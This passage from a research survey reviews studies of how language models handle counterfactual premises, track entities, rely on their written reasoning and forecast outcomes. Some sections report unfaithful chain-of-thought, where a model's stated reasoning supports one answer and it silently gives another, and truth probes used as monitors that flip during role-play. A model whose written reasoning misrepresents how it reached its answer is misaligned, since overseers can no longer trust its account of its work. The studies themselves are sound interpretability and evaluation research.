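GPT-2 repeated the false statement slightly more often after "Fact Check" than after "Redefine". If it had processed "Redefine" as an instruction to accept a new fact, "Fact Check" should have made it repeat the statement less often. Asking a question, which leaves the meaning of the premise unchanged, had a far larger effect than any change of opening word. These results suggest that GPT-2 was completing a repeated sentence. Asking a question lowered the stated word's score by about 20% in GPT-2 and by less than 10% in the larger models, Pythia and Llama.

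Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found the same dependence on repetition. When both sentences had the usual form, GPT-2 gave the remembered word 412 times in 10,000. When only the false statement changed form, as in "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", the number rose to 2,186.

They also tested whether the heads that favor the remembered word act only against false statements. They replaced each false statement with the true one, so that in the iPhone prompt, for example, "Apple" was both in the statement and the correct next word. Amplifying the heads now made the model less accurate. At ten times the normal strength, both GPT-2 and Pythia gave the right word less than 70% of the time. The heads therefore suppress copying whether or not the statement is true.

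Much of the apparent competition between premise and memory in GPT-2 was a choice between two words already in the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the correct word, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft", and the model often copied the word from there. With the heads at ten times their normal strength, GPT-2 gave the correct word in 71% of those cases but only 23% of the others.

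None of these experiments tested what follows from the premise. A model can write "Google" by copying, without changing anything else it would say about the iPhone. A better question would be where the iPhone's developer has its headquarters. If Google developed it, the answer is Mountain View, which is not in the prompt and differs from the remembered answer, Cupertino. To answer correctly, the model has to combine the premise with a fact it learned elsewhere, as in Yamin and colleagues' question about the Eiffel Tower.

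### Keeping track of what each character knows

Each story about Bob and Carla mentions two drinks, so the model has to choose the right one, which takes more than copying. Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. They call the process a lookback because, at the end of the prompt, the model fetches information it stored at an earlier token.

In the Bob and Carla story, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model also copies their marks to the end of the prompt. Attention heads match the two sets of marks to retrieve the drink's position, then use that position to retrieve the word. In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced this position, and the model answered "beer".

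To test the address separately, researchers reversed the order of a story's two sentences and swapped the model's internal states at the two drinks between the two versions. Between layers 33 and 38, this swap made the model name the other drink, although the words in the prompt had not changed.

A third lookback handles sentences such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions". Without such a sentence, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. When the researchers copied in the states from a version of the story in which she can see Bob, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They are less certain how this lookback works, because with only two characters in the story they couldn't determine exactly what information the model retrieves.

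Since the method uses positions rather than particular names or drinks, it should work for combinations that appear in no training text, as we would expect from consequence tracking when invented names replace familiar ones. Prakash and colleagues also report results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The stories are very simple, though. Each container gets one drink and keeps it, so the model never has to revise anything.

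### Following objects through several changes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in which things do change. Each begins with objects in seven numbered boxes. Later sentences add objects, remove them, or move them from one box to another. A prompt might start with an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1, add a watch to Box 1, move the apple there too, and end with "Box 1 contains the". The answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

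To test whether models keep a list of each box's contents and update it after every sentence, as a person with a pencil might, the researchers trained probes on the model's state at the last token of the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B, probes trained to identify which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

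The model therefore seems to collect what it needs once it knows which box matters. It also does not seem to work through the events in order from layer to layer, since probes could not detect the box's earlier contents in earlier layers than its final contents. A failed probe is weak evidence on its own, because the network may store information in a form that a simple classifier can't read. The case is stronger here because the researchers used their account of how the model removes objects to predict new mistakes, which they then found.

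#### An error predicted from the mechanism

When a sentence removes an object, CodeLlama-13B marks the object as removed. A probe could read this mark at both the object's name and the box number, and slightly more accurately at the box number. Erasing the mark at the object's name often made the object reappear in the answer, but erasing it at the box number changed nothing, so the model apparently did not use the mark there.

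A mark on the object alone doesn't record which box the object left. This never matters in the original test, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of problem where the missing information should cause mistakes, with 300 examples of each. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Story | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
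|---|---|---|---|
| A hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still has its pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

The first kind of story is a debatable test because the hat was never in Box 0. A reader could reasonably assume that the writer got the box number wrong and remove the hat from Box 3. The other two kinds don't allow that reading. Erasing the mark brought the missing object back in 73% of CodeLlama's mistakes with the two pills, but in only 24% of its mistakes with the returning peach, where the model also has to track which event came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made the peach mistake, so the larger model must have some way to track order.

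#### Whether this counts as tracking consequences

A method can correctly determine where an object ends up by finding the last event that mentions it, which in the apple example is the move to Box 1. If no two objects share a name, this works for any number of events, without updating a list of what the boxes hold after each one. A model that did this would fit the consequence-tracking hypothesis, because its answers would depend on the events exactly as a correct calculation would. CodeLlama falls short because the mark it uses ignores which box the object left and sometimes which event came last, not because it gathers the events together at the end.

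Collecting events is no longer enough when the effect of one event depends on the results of earlier ones, because the model then has to work out the intermediate results. A simple example is "If Box 1 is empty, put the watch in it." Other examples are the backup gunman and Zhang's rate limiter, whose count depends on which earlier calls it rejected.

A model can track some of these changes in its layers, but it has a fixed number of them. Tang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the number of layers limits how many state changes a network can follow and that a chain of thought can ease the limit. A reasoning model could write down what each box holds after every event and use that text in later steps. The box experiments required an immediate answer from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how well reasoning models do this.

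### Truth, role-play and hypothetical premises

A model should treat a counterfactual premise as true only while it answers the question. Researchers have found directions in models' internal states that separate true statements from false ones, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that these directions are not stable enough to use for checking whether a model has accepted a premise.

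In an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B, researchers paired yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a probe to find a direction in the model's activations that separated the true pairs from the false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The direction flipped, so the probe now classified false answers as true. The probe may therefore have been detecting the expected answer, which is usually also the true one.

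To correct for this, they trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together. They then fed the model a scripted conversation in which it appeared to claim spiritual powers and finally to call itself a god. The new probe's direction also reversed for questions about chakras, the spiritual energy centers discussed in the conversation. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect on the direction. When the script had two copies of a model argue about this, the direction switched back and forth with each speaker.

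Fiction that the user explicitly asked for had much less effect. After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the direction hardly changed for questions about the story's subject. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role in the conversations rather than changing its beliefs. The argument between two copies of the model supports this, since a belief probably wouldn't reverse with every turn.

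The changes mostly stayed within the topic of the conversation, which is encouraging for hypothetical questions. A model asked to suppose that Paris is in Italy should change what it says about the Eiffel Tower but not about sound in a vacuum. But role-play gave the model a reason to keep making false claims when the user asked a new question, which an ordinary what-if question should not do.

The story result does not show that explicit fiction keeps a model from following a premise. Once the story is over, a user who asks whether people could live inside the sun may want the real answer, so leaving the direction unchanged could be correct. A fairer test would ask a question within the hypothetical, such as what the people in the sun would see if they looked out. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this. They also measured the direction after the model had received an answer, so their results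 don't show whether the direction affects which answer the model chooses.

A monitor that uses a fixed truth probe could therefore misclassify a role as a belief, or fail to detect that a false claim now registers as true. It would be just as unreliable for detecting premise drift, because the meaning of the probe's reading can change during the conversation.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

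*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses made-up facts to test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. For example, a prompt might say that Dapri's teacher is Grunkum and Grunkum's neighbor is Sorbit, then ask for the neighbor of Dapri's teacher. The model writes each step, "Grunkum" and then "Sorbit", before giving its answer.

The researchers also ran a version with one fact changed, for instance one where Dapri's teacher is Pellow. Both versions say that Pellow's neighbor is Quandel. They saved the model's internal state at the point where it wrote "Pellow" and copied it into the original run at the point where the model had written "Grunkum", leaving the text unchanged. The answer should change to "Quandel" if the model uses what is stored at that step, but remain "Sorbit" if it worked out the answer separately.

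This is a strict test because only one new answer counts. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, switched to the predicted answer on problems with two to six steps.

| What the researchers changed | Switched to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Internal state at a written step | 76.9% |
| Internal state at a random position | 11.3% |
| Internal state at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
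| The written word itself | 88.2% |

So most of the written steps affected the answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, depended on them less: 54.8% overall, falling from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems. It solved only 120 of the 250 problems in the required format, and the test excludes the rest.

The results don't necessarily support Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's conclusion that editing the text, the usual test, overstates how far answers depend on written reasoning. Even changing the original fact inside the network had the predicted effect only 83% of the time, less often than editing the text. Patching at layer 8 also leaves the first layers unchanged, so later tokens can still pick up traces of "Grunkum" from them. The gap between 76.9% and 88.2% may therefore partly reflect an incomplete intervention. Editing the word also measures a real dependence, because a model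 that continues from its own text is using that text.

The result matters for counterfactuals because the model reached a new conclusion from one changed fact, sometimes through several further steps. But each step was a lookup in the prompt, so the task did not require the model to identify which other facts the change would affect.

#### Planting a mistake in the reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested longer and more varied reasoning by inserting a flawed argument at the start of a model's chain of thought and letting the model continue. Its 7,186 problems cover mathematics, programming, logic, law, scientific tables, medical abstracts and peer review. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments, each of which leads to a particular wrong answer.

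A response counts as faithful if it meets three conditions. The model's reasoning and answer must agree without a planted argument. They must also agree after the argument is planted, unless the model explicitly says what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. And the planted argument must change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. Scoring included only cases where the planted argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached by itself.

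Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of responses were unfaithful. The scores for faithfulness varied widely:

| Model | Faithful responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% |
| Magistral-Small | 26.1% |

Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. A typical case is a silent correction, where the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another without explaining why. This resembles premise drift, because the text starts from one assumption but ends with the answer the model would have given without it. Faithfulness was lowest in programming (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest on legal questions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest this is because a mistake in mathematics must be corrected to reach the right answer, whereas a legal argument can often support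 either side.

The training method also affected faithfulness. In two families of models, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. When the reward depends mainly on the final answer, a model isn't penalized for written reasoning that doesn't lead to that answer.

Some failures on this test are responses that most users would want. Under the third condition, a model fails if it points out the planted mistake and returns to its original conclusion, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. This condition caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, but it makes the overall figure look worse than it should. A planted mistake also differs from a counterfactual premise, which the user wants the model to accept. A model that resists bad arguments might still follow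 a counterfactual premise that the user clearly labels.

### From small tasks to open-ended scenarios

In all the patching experiments above, the researchers knew what to look for because the prompt contained the necessary facts, the correct answer was short, and a second prompt differed in one known way. A question such as "What would have happened if smartphones had never become popular?" meets none of these conditions. A model can answer it in many ways and may word its answer differently every time, so there is no single token at which to compare two runs.

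*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) keeps a written response fixed, changes the prompt, and measures how the probability of each next word in the response changes. This avoids the problem of varying wording. The researchers took real people's accounts of moral dilemmas and added a suggestion that the narrator was in the wrong. This lowered accuracy, measured against an online community's verdicts, from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it. Of 500 responses from each model, 113 of DeepSeek's explicitly acknowledged the suggestion, compared with 4 of Gemma's.

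They then trained an add-on that alters the model's internal states so that it behaves as if the suggestion were present or absent. The most influential changes were often at the words of the question, spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, and much less at words that carry the argument, so someone reading only the argument would miss much of what shaped it. Patching the original models at these places also moved their wording towards what they would have written under the other prompt. In one case, removing the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to say that a person felt guilt than suspicion.

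The method can therefore handle a whole paragraph, but the change tested was a hint about which answer to give, so it has not yet shown how a model works out the effects of a changed event. The add-on also only partly reproduces the difference between the two prompts, capturing just under half of it for the DeepSeek model.

The story of Professor Vance and the comet could connect the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could write one version in which music has no effect on the clouds and another in which a machine clears the sky whenever it detects music. They could ask what would have happened if Vance had played music, end the prompt with "the sky was", and patch states between the versions to find where the model represents the link between music and weather. Google has not released the weights of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the original mistake, so outside researchers can't run this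 experiment on it, but they could use Gemma-27B, which got about half of the same benchmark wrong.

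## Forecasts: recall, conditional prediction and simulated worlds

Patching experiments need a short answer that the researchers know in advance. Nobody knows whether a forecast is right when the model writes it, but events usually settle the matter later. Forecasting therefore looks like a good test of whether a model can follow consequences. The difficulty is that a correct answer can come from several different abilities. In July 2020, for example, the camera company Kodak announced a US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its share price soared. We could ask a model three things about Kodak:

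- **Recall:** Did the shares rise on July 29, 2020?
- **Prediction:** Will they rise tomorrow?
- **Prediction under an action:** Would they rise tomorrow if the government cancelled the loan?

A model can answer the recall question from memory. To predict tomorrow's price, it must have learned which events tend to follow others, and this kind of prediction is on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder. The question about cancelling the loan is on the middle level, because cancelling it would change an event from outside.

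An accurate forecaster can still misjudge the effect of an action. An insurer who knows how many fire engines went to each fire can predict the damage well, because dispatchers send more engines to bigger fires. But the insurer would be badly wrong to conclude that sending fewer engines would reduce the damage, and no one could detect that error from the insurer's forecasting record.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose policy makers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80% leads to distancing and few infections, while a forecast of 30% leads to no distancing and many infections, so every possible forecast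 is wrong. The solution is to make a separate forecast for each action, predicting many infections without distancing and few with it.

Events can only test the forecast for the action that people take. Suppose a forecaster predicts many infections with or without distancing, when distancing would in fact prevent them. Policy makers see no benefit in distancing, so they don't require it, and many infections follow. The forecast for the chosen action was right, and no later event will expose the mistake about distancing. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. They also prove that the usual scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts of events the forecaster can't influence, do not in general reward correct forecasts when the forecast affects the outcome.

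### Lookahead bias

Researchers often test forecasts on past events to avoid waiting for results. This works badly for language models, because a model trained on text up to 2023 may recall what happened in 2020. The resulting inflation of the score is called lookahead bias. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, an index of US shares, with an error of less than 1% for dates within its training period.

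In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test that checks first whether a model has memorized outcomes and then whether the memory affects its forecasts. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023.

To measure memory, they gave the model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". The measure, called lookahead propensity, is the probability that the model assigns to the two definite answers:

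LAP = P(up) + P(down)

For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 without seeing any news. Across company-days from 2012 to 2023, LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases, and in about 42% of them the model was almost certain to answer "unknown". In 7,806 queries about 2024, which is after the training data end, LAP was always below 0.0001.

A definite answer might still be a guess, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the direction the model recalled matched what happened. The recalled direction predicted returns on the half of company-days with higher LAP but had no detectable relation to returns on the other half. The model had therefore memorized some real outcomes.

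For the second part of the test, the model labeled each of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. Each step up this scale was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. When Gao and colleagues took memory into account, the figure was 0.14% where LAP was 0 and 0.30% where it was 1. The difference in returns associated with each step therefore appeared to be about twice as large on days whose outcome the model had memorized.

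Their statistical model explains why memory would have this effect:

forecast = best honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. L is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, and γ is how much of that memory gets into its forecast. If L = 1 and γ = 0.5, half of the surprise leaks into the forecast, and the average squared error falls to a quarter of what it would be without leakage. The test can detect that γ is above zero but does not measure its size.

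The model's labels still predicted returns in 2024, when it could not have memorized them, so memory can't account for all of its success. Each step in the label was associated with a 0.44% higher return, about twice the earlier figure.

The evidence that memory accounts for some of the accuracy has a weakness. LAP was highest in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far. Reading a headline correctly is worth more when prices move a lot, whether or not the model remembers the outcome, so the large price movements could also explain the link between LAP and accuracy. Gao and colleagues point out that this link lost its statistical significance in 2024. But LAP was practically zero for every company that year, so we would expect no link under either explanation.

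The effect was smaller when the model read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted their capital spending two quarters later. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the model's signal by about 12%, compared with about 32% for the headlines. The model recalled much less about capital spending, with LAP below 0.2 in 96% of cases. The amount of bias therefore depends on the subject, and a result for share prices may not apply to other forecasts.

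#### Filtering out remembered forecasts

If a test could identify individual forecasts that rely on memory, researchers could discard them and keep the rest. Roy and colleagues tried this with seven small models, using membership inference scores, which estimate from a model's response to a text whether the text was in its training data. The scores mostly reflected permanent differences between the models. Before the researchers adjusted for these differences, the AUC for identifying which models had trained on a given date was up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the adjustment, it fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

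None of their filters improved trading results after costs, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any of them. An earlier version of the paper reported a 49% improvement. The researchers withdrew that result, partly because they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

The simplest protection against lookahead bias is to test a model only on events after its training data end. Many researchers develop a system on earlier data and test it on later data. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems built on language models and found that 50 reported separating their data this way. This doesn't prevent lookahead bias if the later data also come from before the end of the language model's training data.

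### Four checks on currency forecasts

Testing only on recent events leaves little data, so Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, looked for signs of memory in forecasts for 1996 to 2024. GPT-4o read 174,820 economic data releases, such as inflation and employment figures, with the dates removed. It judged whether each would strengthen or weaken the country's currency. A strategy that bought the two currencies with the best balance of good and bad news and sold the two with the worst had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7 (the average excess return divided by its variability). Izadyar then made four checks:

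1. **Can the model tell when the data appeared?** GPT-4o's guesses of the year were right 5.7% of the time on average. Random guessing among 29 years would be right 3.4% of the time.
2. **Does a model with later training data have an advantage?** GPT-4o's training data end two years after GPT-3.5's. The gap between the two models' signals did not change significantly in those two years.
3. **Does the model remember how economic data and currencies moved together?** Izadyar asked 1,000 times for each correlation. The answers varied widely, and their averages did not match the true values.
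4. **Do the profits resemble those from pure memory?** Izadyar asked GPT-4o which currencies had risen in each month and built a portfolio from the answers. It had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91 up to October 2023, so GPT-4o did remember some currency movements. But the main strategy's returns tended to move in the opposite direction.

The first and fourth checks are the most convincing, because GPT-4o could not use its memory of a particular month without knowing which month it was. The second is weaker because its main statistical test compares the average level of the two models' signals, not how well they predicted returns. If GPT-4o had remembered that some currencies rose and others fell, its average might not have changed. The finding that the two models' signals remained highly correlated is more relevant.

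Izadyar concludes that the checks rule out lookahead bias, but the model could still be using general lessons from later research. The strategy's success came mainly from data on inflation, employment and economic activity, which central banks use to set interest rates. Izadyar cites research from 2007 and 2009 showing that such data help predict exchange rates. A model that applies this lesson to data from 1996 is using knowledge that forecasters did not have then, even if it has memorized no exchange rates.

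#### What hiding names and dates costs

Izadyar could remove dates without losing much, because an inflation figure is informative without one. Company news is harder to anonymize. If we replace "Kodak" with "Company X" but keep the loan and the drug ingredients, a model may still recognize the story, but if we remove those details too, it has almost no information left to use. Caliper had the same problem when it replaced "glass" and "stone" with placeholders.

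Gao and colleagues cite work in which hiding identities or telling the model to respect a historical cutoff failed to prevent recall. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others which found that anonymizing text can do more harm than the lookahead bias it is meant to remove, because it loses information, especially names and numbers. A lower score on anonymized text therefore doesn't show how much of the original score came from memory.

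### Simulated worlds

Even forecasts of future events can't fully test whether a model can predict what would happen if someone took a given action. If the government doesn't cancel Kodak's loan, nobody will see what the share price would have been if it had. Randomized experiments can estimate average effects across many companies or patients, but nobody can run one on a single war or election.

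A simulated world has no such limit, because researchers can copy it, change one copy and let both run. According to *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), the US intelligence research agency IARPA proposed this in 2017 for a programme called FOCUS, in which forecasters would read reports of computer-played games of *Civilization*. Their benchmark, published in November 2026, applies the idea to language models. They described an earlier version in June.

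#### Editing a saved game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Several computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. After 60 turns, the researchers save the game and give the model a written report with tables and a history of events. The model then gives probabilities for events up to 210 turns later, such as a civilization having more than 25 cities.

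To test prediction under an action, they copy the saved game and edit it. One edit changes a civilization's government to a republic, and another adds 500 gold to its treasury. The model makes a baseline forecast without knowing about the edit and a conditional forecast after learning of it. The researchers compare both with what happens in the edited game:

gain = error of baseline forecast − error of conditional forecast

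For yes-or-no events, the error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

All nine models in the main comparison had a positive average gain on both edits, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Lee and colleagues do not give a figure for each model's gain. On forecasts without an edit, Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so even the best model only narrowly beat a constant forecast of 50%. Misreading the reports can't explain these weak forecasts, since all nine models answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly.

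A positive gain also doesn't prove that a model correctly predicted the effect of the edit. Suppose the republic makes no difference, and the civilization reaches 25 cities in both copies of the game. A model that raises its forecast from 40% to 60% when told about the republic cuts its error from 0.36 to 0.16. Its gain is 0.20, even though the effect it predicted doesn't exist. Comparing the change in the forecast with the actual difference between the two games would avoid this.

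Lee and colleagues also ran a pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, to test whether adding a condition to a question would by itself disturb the model's forecasts.

| Condition in the question | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.169 |
| An empty condition that changes nothing | 0.165 |
| The civilization becomes a republic | 0.360 |

The wording alone had almost no effect, but the real intervention sharply worsened the forecasts. A score of 0.360 is worse than answering 50% every time, so Opus must have been confidently wrong about many events. We can't tell from this score whether Opus reacted badly to the news, because Lee and colleagues don't report how its original forecasts would have scored in the edited game. If the new government disrupted the game, the original forecasts might have scored even worse than the revised ones.

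#### A thousand futures

The June version compares each forecast with a single outcome, which may be a fluke. For the November version, Lee and colleagues replayed each saved world 1,000 times with different random events. If a city has a fire in 300 replays, the correct forecast is 30%. They tested 24 models on a simulated epidemic, Freeciv and a city simulator called Micropolis.

Only the epidemic simulation tests interventions. The model reads about the first 20 days of a disease spreading through a region of 5,000 simulated people, then predicts the number of new infections by day 40 or 60. In the intervention version, the model also reads that on day 21, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population receives a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%.

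The difficulty of the forecast depends on how many people are vaccinated. In the four simulated regions, each case would infect 1.8 to 3.9 others if nobody were immune. Vaccinating 90% of people lowers these numbers by 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95), so even the highest falls to about 0.6. The outbreak then dies out in every region, and a forecaster who knows this will be nearly right. Vaccinating 25% lowers the range only to between 1.4 and 3.0, so the disease keeps spreading and the forecaster has to work out how fast.

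The models' errors grew as vaccination coverage fell. On a normalized scale where 0 is perfect, the average error was 0.34 with 90% vaccinated, 0.69 with 50% and 1.08 with 25%. More capable models tended to do better. A simple rule that ignored the vaccine had an error of 2.86, and all 23 models with complete answers beat it, so they did take the intervention into account.

That rule is easy to beat, however. For epidemics without vaccination, Lee and colleagues also compared the models with the standard epidemic equations, applied using only information from the report. The equations had an error of 0.414, and only 7 of the 24 models did better. Most models therefore predicted worse than a short calculation they had enough information to do.

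The next table shows how many models beat a simple rule on each task. In most rows, the rule uses what happened in other simulated worlds.

| World | What the model forecasts | Models that beat the rule |
|---|---|---|
| City | Events with a probability between 5% and 95% | 17 of 24 |
| City | Rare events | 16 of 24 |
| Freeciv | Events with a probability between 5% and 95% | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv | Rare events | 9 of 24 |
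| Freeciv | Events, after learning a new fact | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic | Infections without a vaccine | 19 of 24 |
| Epidemic | Infections with a vaccine | 23 of 23 |

In the Freeciv task with a new fact, the model revises its forecast after being told, for example, that a civilization lost three cities between turns 61 and 90. This fact is an observation, not an intervention. The loss suggests that the civilization was already weak, which helps predict its future. If the researchers had removed three cities by editing the game, the loss would not be evidence about the civilization's earlier strength.

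When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that, on average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. A person using a model to choose between two policies usually needs to know the size of the effect as well as its direction, because a policy that helps slightly may not be worth its cost.

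The researchers ran the models at their lowest available reasoning setting, so these results probably understate what the models can do. The models also saw only a summary of each world, while the replays started from its full state, so some error was unavoidable.

It is harder to know how far the results apply to the real world. New simulated worlds prevent a model from recalling the outcomes, but the model may know the rules of Freeciv or the theory of epidemics from its training text. The models did underestimate how large things could become in both simulated and real settings. Outcomes should have exceeded the models' 75th percentile forecasts 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time for historical measles outbreaks in the United States at 20 weeks.

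### Policies with known effects

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a real policy because a government introduced it in only some places or chose participants by lot. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collects 40 such cases from economics and social science. Some results are what most people would expect, such as a drop in gun deaths after Australia bought back firearms. Others are surprising. When daycare centers in Israel began to fine parents for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy.

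He asked four models what would have happened without each policy. Fourteen cases had yes-or-no questions, and in the other 26 the models had to say whether the outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly. In May 2026, each model answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers in total.

| Model | Direction questions with surprising results | All direction questions | All cases |
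|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% | 69.6% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% | 61.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2% | 51.7% | 67.6% |

The figures for all cases overstate performance, because the correct answer to every yes-or-no question is "no". A model that always said "no" would have scored 100% on those questions.

He concludes that models fail when a finding contradicts intuition, but the direction questions give little support for this. Across all prompts, the models got 69% of the surprising cases right and 68.2% of the obvious ones, and only GPT-4.1 did worse on surprising cases than on direction questions overall. However, asking the models to think step by step helped less on surprising cases, raising accuracy by 13.8 percentage points compared with 26.7 on obvious ones. He takes the smaller gain as a sign that the models' reasoning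 started from an intuition and only partly overcame it.

Only eight questions asked about effects that ran in a surprising direction, and the models scored very low on two of them: 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on laws allowing people to carry concealed guns. They averaged about 79% on the other six, which is better than on the obvious cases. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute the effect of the gun laws.

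The wording of the question could also explain many of the errors. Since the question is about a world without the policy, the model has to reverse the policy's effect. Gun deaths fell after the Australian buyback, so the correct answer is "increase". A model that overlooks the word "not" will answer "decrease". When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the errors were "decrease". He attributes the errors to misleading intuitions, but a missed reversal would also explain why the models did no better on the obvious cases and why writing out the steps helped.

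The daycare question is also ambiguous about the baseline. The expected answer is "decrease", because lateness would have been lower without the fines than it became with them. But without the fines, lateness would probably have stayed about the same as before, so a model could reasonably choose "no significant change".

#### Recall or reasoning

The models could have recalled many of these findings, since He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in their training data. Recall would explain GPT-5.2's 94.5% score on the surprising cases just as well as reasoning would. He argues against recall because the models did no better on more frequently cited studies. However, all 40 studies are well known, so citation counts may be a poor guide to which ones a model remembers. A model may also remember a finding but answer incorrectly because it misreads the question.

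Researchers could test this directly, much as in the Kodak test, by giving the model only the title and date of each study, asking what the study found, and checking whether the model did better on the cases it remembered. They could also use studies published after the training data end. Until someone does this, high scores on the 40 cases don't show that a model could predict the effect of a new policy.

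### Checking a forecast before using it

Suppose the owner of a chain of cafés asks a model whether sales would fall if the cafés raised their prices by 10%. The owner can't inspect the model's internal states but can check several things by asking it more questions.

If the model supports its answer by correctly "predicting" an earlier event, the owner should check whether that event happened before the model's training data ends. Asking about the event with only a name and a date, as Gao and colleagues did, can reveal whether the model already knows the outcome. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that web searches restricted to earlier dates still return later information, so using web search can spoil this test.

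To find the predicted effect of the price rise, the owner should ask the model for sales forecasts with and without it, in separate conversations, and take the difference. The owner can also test an irrelevant condition, such as repainting the storeroom. If this changes the forecast as much as the price rise did, the model is reacting to the presence of a condition rather than to its content.

The owner should also check how the question's wording affects the answer. In He's study, telling the models that some analysts thought the policy had no effect cut their accuracy on direction questions from 72% to 34%. Even telling them they were experienced econometricians lowered it to 53%. The owner should therefore ask a neutral question and then reverse it, for example by asking what would happen if prices stayed the same. Repeating the same question is much less useful. In He's study, taking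 the most common of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes.

If the model cites other cafés that raised prices without losing customers, the owner should ask why those cafés raised prices. They may have done so because they were already busy, and that demand could also explain why they kept their customers. The owner should also compare the model's estimate with a simple calculation, since most models in the epidemic test did worse than such a calculation.

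The best check is to raise prices in a few randomly chosen cafés and compare their sales with those of the rest. No such experiment is possible for one-off decisions or for long-range scenarios like those in WhatIfBench. In those cases, we can check whether a forecast is consistent and whether its assumptions are true, but not whether the predicted effect is right.

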